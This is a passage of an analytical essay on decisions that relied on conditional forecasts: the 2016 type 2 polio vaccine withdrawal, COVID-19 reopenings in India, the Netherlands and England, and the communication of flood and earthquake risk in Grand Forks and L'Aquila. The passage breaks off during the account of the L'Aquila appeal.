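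GPEI knew about some of the gaps. By 2015 it was clear that there would be too little injected vaccine, planners had themselves reduced the stockpile, and researchers had mapped areas of low immunity. But surveillance had missed some outbreaks, and in practice "no persistent outbreak" meant only that surveillance had found none. This is a null result, meaning that a test or period of observation did not find the feared effect. Poor surveillance can produce a null result even when the virus is spreading. Genetic estimates suggest that a vaccine-derived virus began spreading in the Philippines around March 2014, but nobody detected it until June 2019.

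Trying to meet a condition at the last minute could also do harm. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) held two national campaigns with type 2 vaccine back to back in March and April 2016, after almost a year without any. Molodecky and Sutter link this rush to outbreaks that were detected about a year later. The rush cannot explain all of these outbreaks, since their table dates the start of one to November 2015.

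### Two quiet years and a sixfold rise

In the first two years after the withdrawal, only four countries had type 2 outbreaks. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs with large, repeated campaigns, but Nigeria and the DRC did not. Sutter, then a WHO official, called the withdrawal a success based on stool and sewage samples collected in 112 countries over the first 15 months. The samples showed type 2 virus disappearing rapidly from most places, though he acknowledged that several African outbreaks were hard to stop. He later co-wrote the 2024 evaluation, which calls the withdrawal a failure.

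Early samples could not have shown whether immunity was high enough to stop the virus. In simulations by Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens, a population with slightly too little immunity looks much the same for the first six months as one with just enough. In both, the virus keeps circulating at a low level and accumulating mutations. Later it dies out in the population with enough immunity and causes an outbreak in the other.

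Cases rose from 84 in 7 countries in the third year to 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and to more than 1,000 in 24 countries in the fifth. Yet health workers used about 110 million doses of type 2 vaccine against outbreaks in the fourth year, roughly the same as in the third. The stockpile was running low, and manufacturers had stopped making the vaccine in bulk because of strict rules on containing type 2 virus. In the fourth year, 42% of detections were outside recently vaccinated areas. After 44% of cases and sewage detections, more than three months passed before the next local vaccination campaign.

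Some governments delayed because they were waiting for a new, genetically more stable vaccine, which became available in 2021. They had reason to hesitate, because Macklin, O'Reilly and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving epidemiology of poliovirus serotype 2*, found that the live vaccine used against outbreaks was starting new ones. Of the 26 separate vaccine-derived viruses detected in the DRC in the eight years after the withdrawal, 22 came from vaccine given inside the country. Restoring this safeguard had become more dangerous than keeping it had been, because fewer children were immune to the vaccine virus. The new vaccine reduced the problem, but by May 2024 it had still started at least 15 outbreaks, with 94 cases.

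By the spring of 2024, vaccine-derived outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion on outbreak response. Molodecky and Sutter describe a tenfold increase from the 318 cases in the six years before the withdrawal, but that comparison leaves out the children whom the type 2 vaccine would have paralysed directly. At the old rates, eight more years of vaccination would have paralysed about 1,000 to 1,700 children, either directly or through outbreaks, so the failed withdrawal paralysed perhaps two to three times as many children as carrying on would have. This estimate is rough, because the outbreak vaccine must also have paralysed some children directly, and vaccine-derived outbreaks might have grown without a withdrawal.

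Polio cases continue in 2026, though detections in Africa are falling. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports 183 cases in WHO's African Region for the year to September. The target for ending type 2 outbreaks has become less ambitious. In July 2024, the goal was to have certified the elimination of vaccine-derived type 2 virus by 2028 (WHO, *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2024). By May 2026, it was to stop the outbreaks by 2028 and certify elimination afterwards (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). After the forty-fifth meeting, WHO again extended its emergency recommendations on the international spread of polio, which date from 2014 (GPEI, *Public Health Emergency Status*).

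### Broken conditions or a failed response

According to the modellers, GPEI and national governments did not do what the forecast assumed. Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, tried to measure how much this mattered. They restarted their model from the actual conditions of 2016 and ran it 100 times for each of several responses. With the recommended response, type 2 transmission had ended by the close of 2026 in 87% of runs. They then substituted the response countries had actually delivered, which typically began with two campaigns and in some places reached as few as 15% of children. No version with this weaker response ended transmission in more than 70% of runs. Even with an ideal new vaccine whose weakened virus never regained its strength, transmission ended in only 64%.

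The 94% and 87% figures measure success differently, but comparing them directly suggests that the poor starting position accounted for a drop of about 7 percentage points. The weak response accounted for a drop of at least 17. The modellers also found that the recommended response would probably have used less vaccine than the stockpile held, because an outbreak that ends early needs fewer doses. The weak response therefore helped cause the later shortage, which also weakened the response.

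Molodecky and Sutter agree that the main cause was the failure to stop outbreaks, but they give equal importance to leaders' slowness to see how serious the problem had become. GPEI had not defined failure or planned a formal review. A draft of the evaluators' checklist, GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*, adds that the initiative got a new head in December 2014 and another in early 2016. When cases rose sixfold between the third and fourth years, the new leadership had no agreed point at which to change course.

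The evaluators list the shortage of injected vaccine first among the contributing factors, but the modellers Thompson and Kalkowska (2020), in *Reflections on Modeling Poliovirus Transmission and the Polio Eradication Endgame*, argue that the injected vaccine should never have been a condition, because it hardly slows transmission and took money from oral vaccine campaigns. Their group's later results fit poorly with this view. When the group simulated removing the injected vaccine from routine schedules in poorer countries, the recommended response with the existing oral vaccine succeeded in no more than 60% of runs, compared with 87% when every country used the injected vaccine.

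The modellers also used their own model to judge their forecast, so the exercise cannot show that the 94% was correct. Nobody can check that figure against events, because its conditions did not hold. It is also doubtful that every country could have met them. Most of the affected countries had eliminated wild polio in the past, and Pakistan stopped type 2 outbreaks twice, so a strong response was possible in difficult places. But the Nigerian government did not control parts of Borno, and vaccinators and surveillance staff had been unable to reach them for years. Reaching the assumed 80% coverage there would have required the government to regain control.

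### Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

Thompson and Kalkowska acknowledge that their group assumed GPEI and national governments would follow all of the group's recommendations. This is a reasonable way to advise on a plan, because an official choosing between a strong and a weak response needs to see what each would achieve, and can't see that in a model that blends the two. Epidemiologists may also have no special insight into whether a health ministry will find the money for a fifth campaign.

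But an official deciding whether to withdraw the vaccine at all needs the overall chance of success, calculated like the overall outbreak risk in the earlier vaccine-uptake example. Let *q* be the probability that countries respond as recommended, and *s* the chance of success if they do not. Then

P(success) = 0.94*q* + *s*(1 − *q*).

Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens published the figures needed to estimate *s*. If health workers used the live vaccine against outbreaks for only one year or not at all, and otherwise relied on the injected vaccine, the chance of failure rose above 60%. With no outbreak response at all, it rose above 85%. So *s* is below 40% in the first case and below 15% in the second.

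| Chance that countries respond as recommended (*q*) | Overall chance of success if they would otherwise rely on the injected vaccine | Overall chance of success if they would otherwise not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | At most 89% | At most 86% |
| 70% | At most 78% | At most 70% |
| 50% | At most 67% | At most 55% |
| 30% | At most 56% | At most 39% |

Countries' actual responses fell between these alternatives. They used the live vaccine, but often too late and in too small an area. The table still shows that *q* mattered more than any likely refinement of the model. If *q* was 70%, raising the forecast for a perfect response from 94% to 99% would have added only 3.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success.

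A long list of conditions makes *q* smaller than it may seem. If there are five independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the overall chance of success is at most 72%, using the more favourable value of *s*. Real conditions tend to fail together, because a country that cannot run good campaigns will have low immunity beforehand and a poor response afterwards. This makes it more likely that all five hold, but it also makes failures worse, because several protections are missing at once.

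A condition that somebody can check doesn't need a probability. By April 2016 GPEI knew that it had half the injected vaccine it needed, so the relevant forecast from then on was one that started from half the supply. For conditions that depend on future behaviour, such as the speed of outbreak response, the best evidence is past performance. Thompson's group had been pointing out slow and poor-quality responses since the early 2000s, which was a reason to set *q* well below 100%. Thompson and Kalkowska have since concluded that modellers should represent what agencies are likely to do, either alongside the best strategy or instead of it. When their group did this, the updated model showed that GPEI would fail to control type 2 outbreaks.

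They also saw decision makers choose among competing models to support policies they already preferred. Publishing a realistic forecast would not prevent this, but it would make the 94% harder to quote without its conditions.

An unconditional forecast also helps to decide whether to wait. GPEI's rules allowed for a delay to at least April 2017 if a persistent outbreak was found. A year's delay would have left about 130 to 210 more children paralysed. If a failed withdrawal would paralyse 3,300, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of failure by at least 4 to 6 percentage points. If failure would mean 50,000 cases, as in the original model, a reduction of less than half a point is enough. This calculation counts only paralysis and assumes that GPEI would have used the year to close its gaps.

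### Advice for the next withdrawal

GPEI intends to eventually withdraw the remaining oral vaccine, which covers types 1 and 3. Type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people without immunity whom it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2, so a type 1 outbreak would paralyse about ten times as many people as a type 2 outbreak of the same size. Molodecky and Sutter estimated in 2024 that meeting the conditions for this withdrawal would take at least five years of maximal effort.

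They propose that GPEI should first end every persistent vaccine-derived outbreak, of any type, and show that it can close new ones within six months. Officials would then have evidence for *q* in the calculation above, rather than an assumption about future performance, before relying on the 94%.

They also want GPEI to decide in advance what counts as success or failure, and what it will do if it fails. It would review progress every three months and make a final judgment at the end of the second year. The choice of measure would matter a great deal. Two years after the 2016 withdrawal, a count of cases or infected countries would have looked encouraging, but the outbreaks in Nigeria and the DRC would have broken a rule that no outbreak may last longer than six months, while most children still had some immunity.

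Another proposal is to commission a second team of critics to look for weaknesses in the plan. GPEI's technical advisers usually met four times a year before the 2016 withdrawal and still missed the lack of a fallback plan. The evaluators also want manufacturers to keep producing the withdrawn vaccine for more than five years, with the period restarting after each outbreak. In 2016, by contrast, bulk production had already ended, and that summer GPEI destroyed the stocks of the old three-type vaccine that manufacturers still held. Restoring the safeguard would therefore take longer than the virus would take to spread.

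The evaluators' most debatable suggestion is to withdraw the vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, and ending with the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. Thompson and Kalkowska favour a coordinated withdrawal, because a country that stops early can import live vaccine virus from one still using the vaccine. Phasing would limit the damage from a mistake and give GPEI practice at collecting old stock. But the first regions had few type 2 outbreaks even after 2016, so success there would be weak evidence that health workers could stop an outbreak in northern Nigeria or the eastern DRC.

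## Checking whether the model still fits: COVID-19 reopening decisions

The polio modellers could list most of their conditions before anyone withdrew the vaccine. Covid-19 forecasters had a harder task, because they used recent case counts to estimate how fast the virus spread while both the virus and people's behaviour kept changing. Such a forecast holds only while the estimated rates stay roughly constant. India, the Netherlands and England each relaxed safeguards, or declined to add them, while such forecasts were circulating.

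### India, October 2020 to May 2021

In October 2020, a panel appointed by India's Department of Science and Technology announced that the country's epidemic had peaked in September. According to the slides of the Covid-19 Supermodel Committee's *National Supermodel of COVID-19 with Projections*, all activities could resume, and "minimal" symptomatic infections would remain by the end of February 2021, if people kept following safety protocols. The forecast was conditional, and the panel warned that relaxing precautions could lead to as many as 2.6 million infections within a month.

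Most infected people in India never took a test, and the panel had to work out how many there were from the cases that testing did find. The reasoning starts from the fact that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. If confirmed cases level off after a few million, and people's behaviour has not changed, many millions more must have caught the virus and become immune without anyone noticing. Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021), in *SUTRA*, set out a later version of the model in which this step is explicit. Their main equation can be rearranged as

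new detected cases tomorrow = *β* × *T* × (1 − *C*/(*kP*)).

Here *T* is the number of detected cases who are still infected, *C* is all the cases detected so far, *P* is the population, and *β* is the rate of spread. *k* is roughly the share of infections that testing detects multiplied by the share of the population that the epidemic has reached. Modellers can estimate *k* from case counts, but not the two shares separately. If *k* is 1%, testing may be finding one infection in 50 in an epidemic that has reached half the population, or one in 100 in an epidemic that has reached everyone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the same case counts are compatible with infinitely many totals of undetected infections. Modellers need outside evidence to choose between them, such as a survey that tests a sample of people for antibodies.

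The national survey did not support the panel's choice. It found antibodies in about 7% of people at the end of August, compared with the model's estimate of 14%. The panel printed both numbers on one slide and estimated that the share had since risen to about 30%. The panel estimated 60 to 65 undetected infections for every detected case, while the Indian Council of Medical Research, which ran the survey, estimated 26 to 32, according to an extract from Abantika Ghosh's book *Billions Under Lockdown* in Scroll.in. When Agrawal's group later fitted its model to a survey from December 2020, it estimated 32 total infections per detected case, about half its original figure.

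Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar (2020), in *Modelling the spread of SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, reported that surveys in Delhi had found antibodies in 23.5% of people in July and 33% in September, in line with their model. They suggested that, "if the model is correct", India might already have reached herd immunity, the point at which too few people remain susceptible for an epidemic to grow, but they still called personal precautions crucial. Delhi then had 5,739 new cases on 29 October, well above its September peak of 4,473. Frontline, an Indian magazine, pointed out at the time that this surge was hard to reconcile with herd immunity.

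Gautam Menon, a physicist at Ashoka University who models epidemics, wrote that the model fell below the minimum standard of acceptability and that none of the paper's three authors had expertise in epidemiology. The panel's slides list members from the national institutes of epidemiology and virology, so the common complaint that it had no epidemiologists or virologists looks mistaken.

Even so, the forecast looked accurate for four months. Cases fell through the winter, and by the end of February India had confirmed about 11.1 million in total, close to the 10.6 million symptomatic infections the panel had projected.

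Beds in government hospitals rose from 631,222 in April 2020 to 760,100 in January 2021, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Availability of Beds in Hospitals* (2021). But official figures also show a modest reduction in hospital preparations over the same winter. IndiaSpend's *As COVID-19 Cases Increased, Oxygen Beds Fell, Data Show* (2021) used ministry data to show that the numbers of dedicated Covid hospitals and beds with oxygen each fell by 6% between December and April. Some states had cut much more. Haryana had 79% fewer intensive care beds in January 2021 than in April 2020, and Punjab had 70% fewer, according to Down To Earth's *Government hospitals in Maharashtra added just 672 ICU beds* (2021).

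The most visible closures were in Delhi, where the Home Ministry ordered two of the largest Covid centres to shut because cases were steadily declining (Republic's *Sardar Patel COVID care centre to close amid Delhi's falling cases* (2021)). One of them, with 10,000 beds, stopped operating on 23 February 2021. The Hindu's *ITBP-run COVID-19 care centre awaits MHA order to restart* (2021) reported that on 19 April, with the city's hospitals overwhelmed, its staff were still waiting for an order to restart. The order came that week and covered 500 beds with oxygen.

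Several health experts defended the reductions. T. Sundararaman, a former dean of health systems studies at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, told IndiaSpend that giving empty Covid beds to other patients was "actually a good thing", provided the government could quickly return them to Covid use. The lost 6% also cannot explain the oxygen shortage. Hospitals used 3,842 tonnes of medical oxygen on 12 April. Nine days later the government told the Delhi High Court that the country needed more than 8,000 tonnes a day and could produce about 7,200. Officials had been slow to expand oxygen production, a safeguard that probably mattered more than the lost beds. In November 2020 a parliamentary committee had told the government to prepare for a second wave and boost oxygen production immediately, according to The Week's *What led to India's COVID crisis* (2021).

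There is little evidence that the panel's forecast caused any of these decisions. Officials cited falling cases as the reason for the Delhi closures. M. Vidyasagar, who chaired the panel, said the government had asked the panel for its views only three or four times since July 2020 (Scroll.in's *Coronavirus*). Ghosh writes that some officials disliked the October announcement because they wanted people to stay careful through the festival season and the winter. The health minister declared on 7 March that India was in the "endgame" of the pandemic, two days before Agrawal tweeted that there would be no second wave (The Caravan's *Scientific uncertainties, weak institutions, and nationalism led to COVID-19 devastation*). The forecast may well have strengthened optimism that falling cases had already created. Few people were in a position to challenge it, since the national scientific task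 force reportedly did not meet between 11 January and 15 April (The Quint).

By the end of April India was reporting about 400,000 new cases a day. Confirmed deaths roughly doubled in two months, from about 162,000 at the end of March to 322,384 on 28 May. Babu, Ray and colleagues (2021), who give these death counts in *COVID-19 Pandemic in India*, think the true numbers were far higher.

As the wave grew, Vidyasagar was quoted as saying that the panel had given officials "informal inputs" about it from the first week of March, followed by a formal one on 2 April (Madhyamam's *PM was warned about COVID's re-emergence in March*). He then contradicted this in a statement signed with Agrawal and Kanitkar, which called reports of a March warning "incorrect" (*Scientists working on SUTRA model for charting trajectory of COVID-19*). They said that they met a senior official on 2 April and forecast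 a peak of about 100,000 daily cases by the third week of that month. The next day Vidyasagar told a television channel that the forecast had been for 120,000 cases in mid-May. The signed version is more credible, because a news agency reported the mid-April peak on 2 April and Agrawal had publicly ruled out a second wave in March. Even if officials received a warning on 2 April, it was far too mild, since India passed 100,000 daily cases three days later.

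Agrawal and colleagues' later analysis helps explain these errors. They divide the epidemic into phases, each beginning with a "drift period" in which the rates are still changing and the forecasts are unstable. One drift period began on 11 February and lasted 35 days, during which the rate of spread doubled as the Delta variant arrived. Another began on 30 March and lasted 25 days. Agrawal's tweet and the forecast of 2 April both fell within these periods. So did his late-February estimate that India would have about 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks, when it actually had about ten million.

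### The Netherlands, June and July 2021

Dutch nightclubs reopened on 26 June 2021, when the government also lifted most of its other restrictions. Visitors had to show a recent negative test, proof of vaccination or proof of recovery, and clubs that checked could drop the 1.5-metre distancing rule. Fewer than 1,000 people a day were testing positive at the time.

The modelling behind the reopening dealt mainly with hospital admissions. The national public health institute, RIVM, projected these from vaccination progress and contact between age groups, and expected hospitals to have room over the summer. A model like this represents average contacts, so it is poorly suited to a sudden change in which thousands of young people, most of them not yet fully vaccinated, spend the same night in crowded rooms. For these gatherings, the government relied on entry tests, which trial events earlier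 in the year had suggested could keep the risk low.

The entry rules had two weaknesses. A negative test was valid for 40 hours, long enough for someone to become infectious after taking it. People who received the single-dose Janssen vaccine could also get a pass the same day, before the vaccine had had time to work. The health minister, Hugo de Jonge, promoted this with the phrase "dancing with Janssen". Meanwhile, the Delta variant was replacing Alpha. At one club in Enschede, more than 160 of about 600 visitors on the opening night later tested positive.

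Confirmed cases rose from about 8,500 in the week to 6 July to about 52,000 the following week, doubling roughly every 2.7 days. People infected in a club who need hospital care are typically admitted about ten days later. At that rate, infections grow thirteenfold in ten days, so a reviewer who watched only hospital admissions would have noticed the problem very late.

On 9 July the prime minister, Mark Rutte, announced that nightclubs would close again the next day and that bars would shut at midnight. He defended the reopening at first, but on 12 July he apologised and called it an error of judgement.

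The forecast mattered more here than in India, because expected hospital capacity was a stated reason for reopening. That expectation largely held, with several hundred people in hospital at the wave's peak, compared with more than 2,500 in April. The model was suited to predicting whether hospitals would cope, but the government needed to find out separately whether infections would surge among people in their twenties. Giving Janssen recipients an immediate pass was a political choice that did not follow from any model.

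### England, July and December 2021

In England, by contrast, the modellers were alarmed and ministers relaxed restrictions anyway. The government had planned to lift the last legal limits on social contact on 21 June 2021, but postponed this by four weeks because of the Delta variant. It lifted them on 19 July, when nightclubs reopened and masks stopped being compulsory.

SPI-M-O, the group of modellers advising the government, expected a large wave. Its central scenarios had hospital admissions peaking at 1,000 to 2,000 a day and deaths at 100 to 200 a day. The peak would be much higher if people returned to pre-pandemic levels of mixing at once than if they took months. Ministers accepted that cases would rise, and the health secretary said they might reach 100,000 a day across the UK. But ministers argued that a further delay would push the wave into the autumn and winter, when schools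 would be open and hospitals busier. The modelling therefore influenced the timing of the decision, even though its scenarios were unwelcome.

Average daily cases in the UK peaked at just under 50,000 around 20 July and had fallen by nearly half two weeks later. Around the same time, schools closed for the summer, the European football championship ended, and the contact-tracing app sent almost 700,000 alerts in one week advising people to isolate. Most people changed their habits slowly after the law changed on 19 July, and surveys by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that people still had far fewer daily contacts than before the pandemic.

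In December the Omicron variant arrived, and the government brought in Plan B, which included working from home, masks in more places and Covid passes for large venues. Modellers projected what would happen if ministers did nothing more. On 20 December the Cabinet decided against further restrictions for the time being, and it added none over Christmas and New Year.

| Scenarios for England | Projected daily peak | What happened (weekly averages) |
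|---|---|---|
| July 2021, hospital admissions | 1,000–2,000 | Below 1,000 throughout the summer and autumn |
| July 2021, deaths | 100–200 | About 100 or fewer in the summer, somewhat more in the autumn |
| December 2021, hospital admissions | 3,000–10,000 | About 2,000 |
| December 2021, deaths | 600–6,000 | Fewer than 300 |

The July outcome was near or just below the bottom of the range, and the December outcome was clearly below it. The London School did better than the combined range suggests. Its most optimistic December scenario had admissions peaking at a little over 2,000 a day, close to what happened.

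The December gap arose mainly because the modellers generally assumed that Omicron was as likely as Delta to put an infected person in hospital. They had almost no British data on this. Early reports from South Africa suggested that Omicron was milder, but the population there was younger and many people had already had Covid. Two days after the Cabinet met, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the risk of a hospital stay was 40 to 45% lower than with Delta, and the UK Health Security Agency soon put the reduction at 50 to 70%. Halving the severity in the December scenarios gives 1,500 to 5,000 admissions a day, a range that includes the actual figure.

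People also changed their behaviour without being told to. Many cancelled parties or tested themselves before seeing relatives, and millions got booster doses that month. The scenarios stated that they assumed no new legal restrictions, and that condition was met, but people were more cautious than they would have been if nobody had been worried. Some of that caution was probably a response to the scenarios.

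Graham Medley, the chair of SPI-M-O, said publicly that his group modelled what officials asked for, and that officials were mostly interested in situations that might require a decision. The resulting scenarios were weighted towards bad outcomes and had no probabilities attached. Ministers who treated the middle of the range as the most likely result would have overestimated the danger. The ministers' decision turned out well, but on 20 December they did not yet have the British estimates of severity, so the outcome alone cannot show that they had good grounds for it.

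### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can look for the assumption that would change the decision if it were wrong, then work out how wrong it would have to be. In Open's *Indian super model to predict Covid spread lacked clarity*, Menon says the Indian panel's main failure was to overestimate how many people had been infected. A rough calculation suggests that the rate of spread mattered more. Suppose the panel was right that 30% of Indians were immune, and that this was just enough to stop the epidemic growing while people took precautions. With the same precautions but no immunity, each infected person would infect 1/0.7, or about 1.4, others. If a new variant doubles that number to about 2.9, the epidemic grows until 65% of people are immune. If only 15% were immune at the start, the figure is 58%. On either estimate of past infections, India had far too little immunity to stop such a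 variant. Babu and colleagues point out that cases surged in Pune in early 2021 even though surveys had found that more than half the population had already been infected.

The same test would have helped in England, where the assumption to vary was Omicron's severity. Nobody could know the right value in mid-December, but a reviewer could have asked for results at 100%, 50% and 25% of Delta's severity. Ministers would then have seen that the case for new restrictions depended on how severe Omicron was, which data from British hospitals were likely to show within days. That was a reason to prepare restrictions but wait briefly before imposing them.

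A second check is whether conditions have changed since the modellers fitted the model. Anyone relying on a forecast can do part of this check routinely by comparing predicted and actual cases each week, much as Agrawal and colleagues detect a new phase when recent cases stop satisfying their equation. If the gap keeps growing in one direction, the forecast no longer holds, even if the modellers have not yet produced a new one. Babu and colleagues warn that such forecasts deteriorate rapidly beyond a few weeks, so even without a growing gap, a projection from October should have had little influence on decisions by February.

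Case counts reveal a change only after it has begun to affect them, so the reviewer also needs triggers. These are observable events, named in advance, that reopen the decision. A faster-spreading variant is an obvious trigger. Four members of India's virus-sequencing consortium said they had told the government in March about a dangerous new variant, according to The Wire's *After Centre Ignored INSACOG Warning, Surge Undoes 'Supermodel' Predictions* (2021). Renu Swarup, the official whose department led the consortium, disputed the word "warning" and said she had never seen a report predicting an exponential rise. Both accounts could be true, because sequencing can identify a variant without predicting how many people will catch it. Menon thought no model could have predicted the mutation, but once it was identified, officials did not need a case forecast to know that a model fitted to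 the older virus might no longer apply.

Changes in behaviour should also trigger a check of the model. A planned reopening is one such change, because it alters the contact rates that the modellers have just estimated. The Dutch government could have opened clubs in one region first, or set a number of cases among people in their twenties at which clubs would close again. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic if people stay cautious after the rules end, as happened in England.

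The reviewer should also ask whether independent models agree, and which assumptions they share. The Indian panel was asked to combine successful forecasting models, but it presented the results of only one. Babu and colleagues write that it would be "audacious" to base public health decisions on a single model, though they add that an average of models with very different assumptions can be hard to interpret. England had several university groups working separately, and the differences between their results gave ministers some idea of the uncertainty. In December, however, most of them used the same assumption about severity, so their agreement that hospitals were in danger was no evidence that the assumption was right. A better test is often a measurement that the modellers have not used. India had two by the end of October 2020, the national antibody survey and the new surge in Delhi,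 and both suggested that more people were still at risk than the panel had estimated.

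## Checking how uncertainty reached the decision maker: floods, earthquakes and tsunamis

British ministers saw a range of outcomes before they decided against new restrictions in December 2021. Many decision makers see much less of the uncertainty, because a forecast often passes through several people before it reaches them, and each can leave some out. Flood defenders in North Dakota worked from a single number, and residents of L'Aquila, Italy, heard a reassurance that went far beyond what seismologists knew. Executives of a Japanese power company heard how uncertain a tsunami estimate was, but took the uncertainty as a reason to wait. In Valencia, Spain, officials lost track of a flood channel after its flow fell.

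### A single number for the Red River, 1997

Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, face each other across the Red River, which often floods when the snow melts. On 27 February 1997, after months of heavy snow, the US National Weather Service published an outlook for that spring's crest, the highest level the river would reach. It predicted a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if the usual amount did. The cities raised their levees to 52 feet, three feet above the higher figure, according to a flood history by the North Dakota Department of Mineral Resources. On 22 April the river crested at 54.35 feet. The National Weather Service (1998) put the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion, and attributed no deaths directly to the flood. Residents mocked the forecasters by spray-painting "49 feet" on ruined houses, according to MPR News'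 *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

Both figures were scenarios, and the National Weather Service offered none for a wetter spring than usual. Its own review, *Service Delivery*, concluded that the river had about an even chance of reaching or passing the higher figure. But many users read the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. On 8 April, the Grand Forks Herald wrote that experts were still forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest". *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, includes this example from the policy researcher Roger Pielke.

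By then the assumption of normal precipitation behind the 49-foot figure had failed, because a blizzard on 5 and 6 April had brought one to three inches, already more than normal. A National Weather Service timeline shows that forecasters responded by dropping the words "with normal precipitation" and keeping the number. They repeated it every day until 13 April while they worked out what the blizzard had changed. Residents had expected the figure to rise after the storm, and when it did not, many concluded that it must be precise. The figure was also only 0.2 feet above the record set in 1979 by a flood the city had survived.

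The first forecast based on the new conditions, issued on 14 April, was 50 feet, and four days later the forecast was 54 feet. Crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to switch to protecting critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods.

The National Weather Service could have published its past errors with the outlook. Its *Forecasting Methodology* lists the March outlooks for East Grand Forks since 1980, with some years missing.

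| Year | Outlook with normal precipitation (feet) | Actual crest (feet) | Crest above or below outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0 |
| 1982 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
| 1986 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
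| 1996 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |
| 1997 | 49.0 | 54.35 | +5.35 |

Before 1997, the outlooks had missed the crest by an average of 3.2 feet. The cities had allowed a margin of three feet, but in one of the eleven earlier years the crest had exceeded the outlook by more than that. It also did so in 1979, which the list omits. The early March prediction that year was 44.5 feet and the crest was 48.8, which makes two years in twelve. Anyone with these figures could have seen that levees at 52 feet had roughly a 10 to 15% chance of being too low. The Department of Mineral Resources writes that the Service did not mention an uncertainty of 2 to 10%, but this range appears to come from interviews in which forecast users gave their own guesses, so the record is a better guide.

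Even the record would have understated the danger, since no earlier outlook on the list had been five feet or more too low. Forecasters predict how much water will flow past a town, then convert the flow into a height using a curve fitted to measurements from earlier floods. On 14 April they expected 110,000 cubic feet per second, compared with a peak of 82,000 in the 1979 flood. Their software automatically extended the curve beyond those measurements without an explicit warning. The US Army Corps of Engineers had also been overconfident about this conversion. In an earlier study of the same river, it had assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 feet for large floods, but the figure rose to 1.55 feet when its engineers included data from 1997 (National Academies Press' *Case Studies*).

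The cities knew from 1966 that preparing for a higher crest would cost money. Forecasters that year predicted up to 51 feet, but the river reached only 45.55. The federal government repaid the two cities about $5.3 million, in 1998 prices, for levees, cleanup and repairs. Spending the same amount on extra height in 1997 would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $3.6 billion flood by just 0.15 percentage points. Higher levees might still have failed, because deep early snow had kept the ground from freezing hard and the embankments were weaker than usual, with some giving way at 51.6 feet. But people who knew the range could also have moved their belongings out earlier or bought flood insurance, which few did despite a federal advertising campaign.

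Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, faults forecasters for communicating the uncertainty poorly and local officials for planning only for what they thought most likely. The forecasters' outlooks were better at the other main points on the river, where they were accurate to within one or two feet, and the early warning helped the Corps obtain $8 million for flood defences.

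### A low probability becomes a reassurance: L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months before the large one. A local laboratory technician was alarming people with his own predictions, and on 30 March 2009 a tremor reached magnitude 4. The Civil Protection Department called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, the government's panel of expert advisers, for the next day.

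At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out. The volcanologist Franco Barberi saw no reason to treat a swarm of small tremors as a sure sign of a strong one. Both statements were correct, but neither mentioned that the danger was higher than in a quiet week. Most Italian swarms of this kind end without a large earthquake, but some do not. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake is 1 in 10,000 in a normal week and a swarm raises it a hundredfold, to 1%. An earthquake is "unlikely" in both weeks, so the word does not tell residents what they need to know, which is that their risk has risen.

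Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, was not a seismologist. Before the experts met, he told journalists that "the scientific community tells us there is no danger" because the tremors were steadily discharging energy, which he called favourable. This was wrong, since a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 one, and a few months of small shocks therefore make almost no difference.

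Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April another tremor, of magnitude 3.9, shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, and his wife discussed whether the family should spend the night outdoors, and decided to stay in. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people, including Vittorini's wife and daughter.

Prosecutors argued that the official's reassurance had led people to sleep indoors (Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*). The manslaughter charges covered 29 of the deaths (Eos). In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six experts and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote that they had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by the department's head, Guido Bertolaso (Physics World). On appeal, the experts' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear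 causal link (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*).

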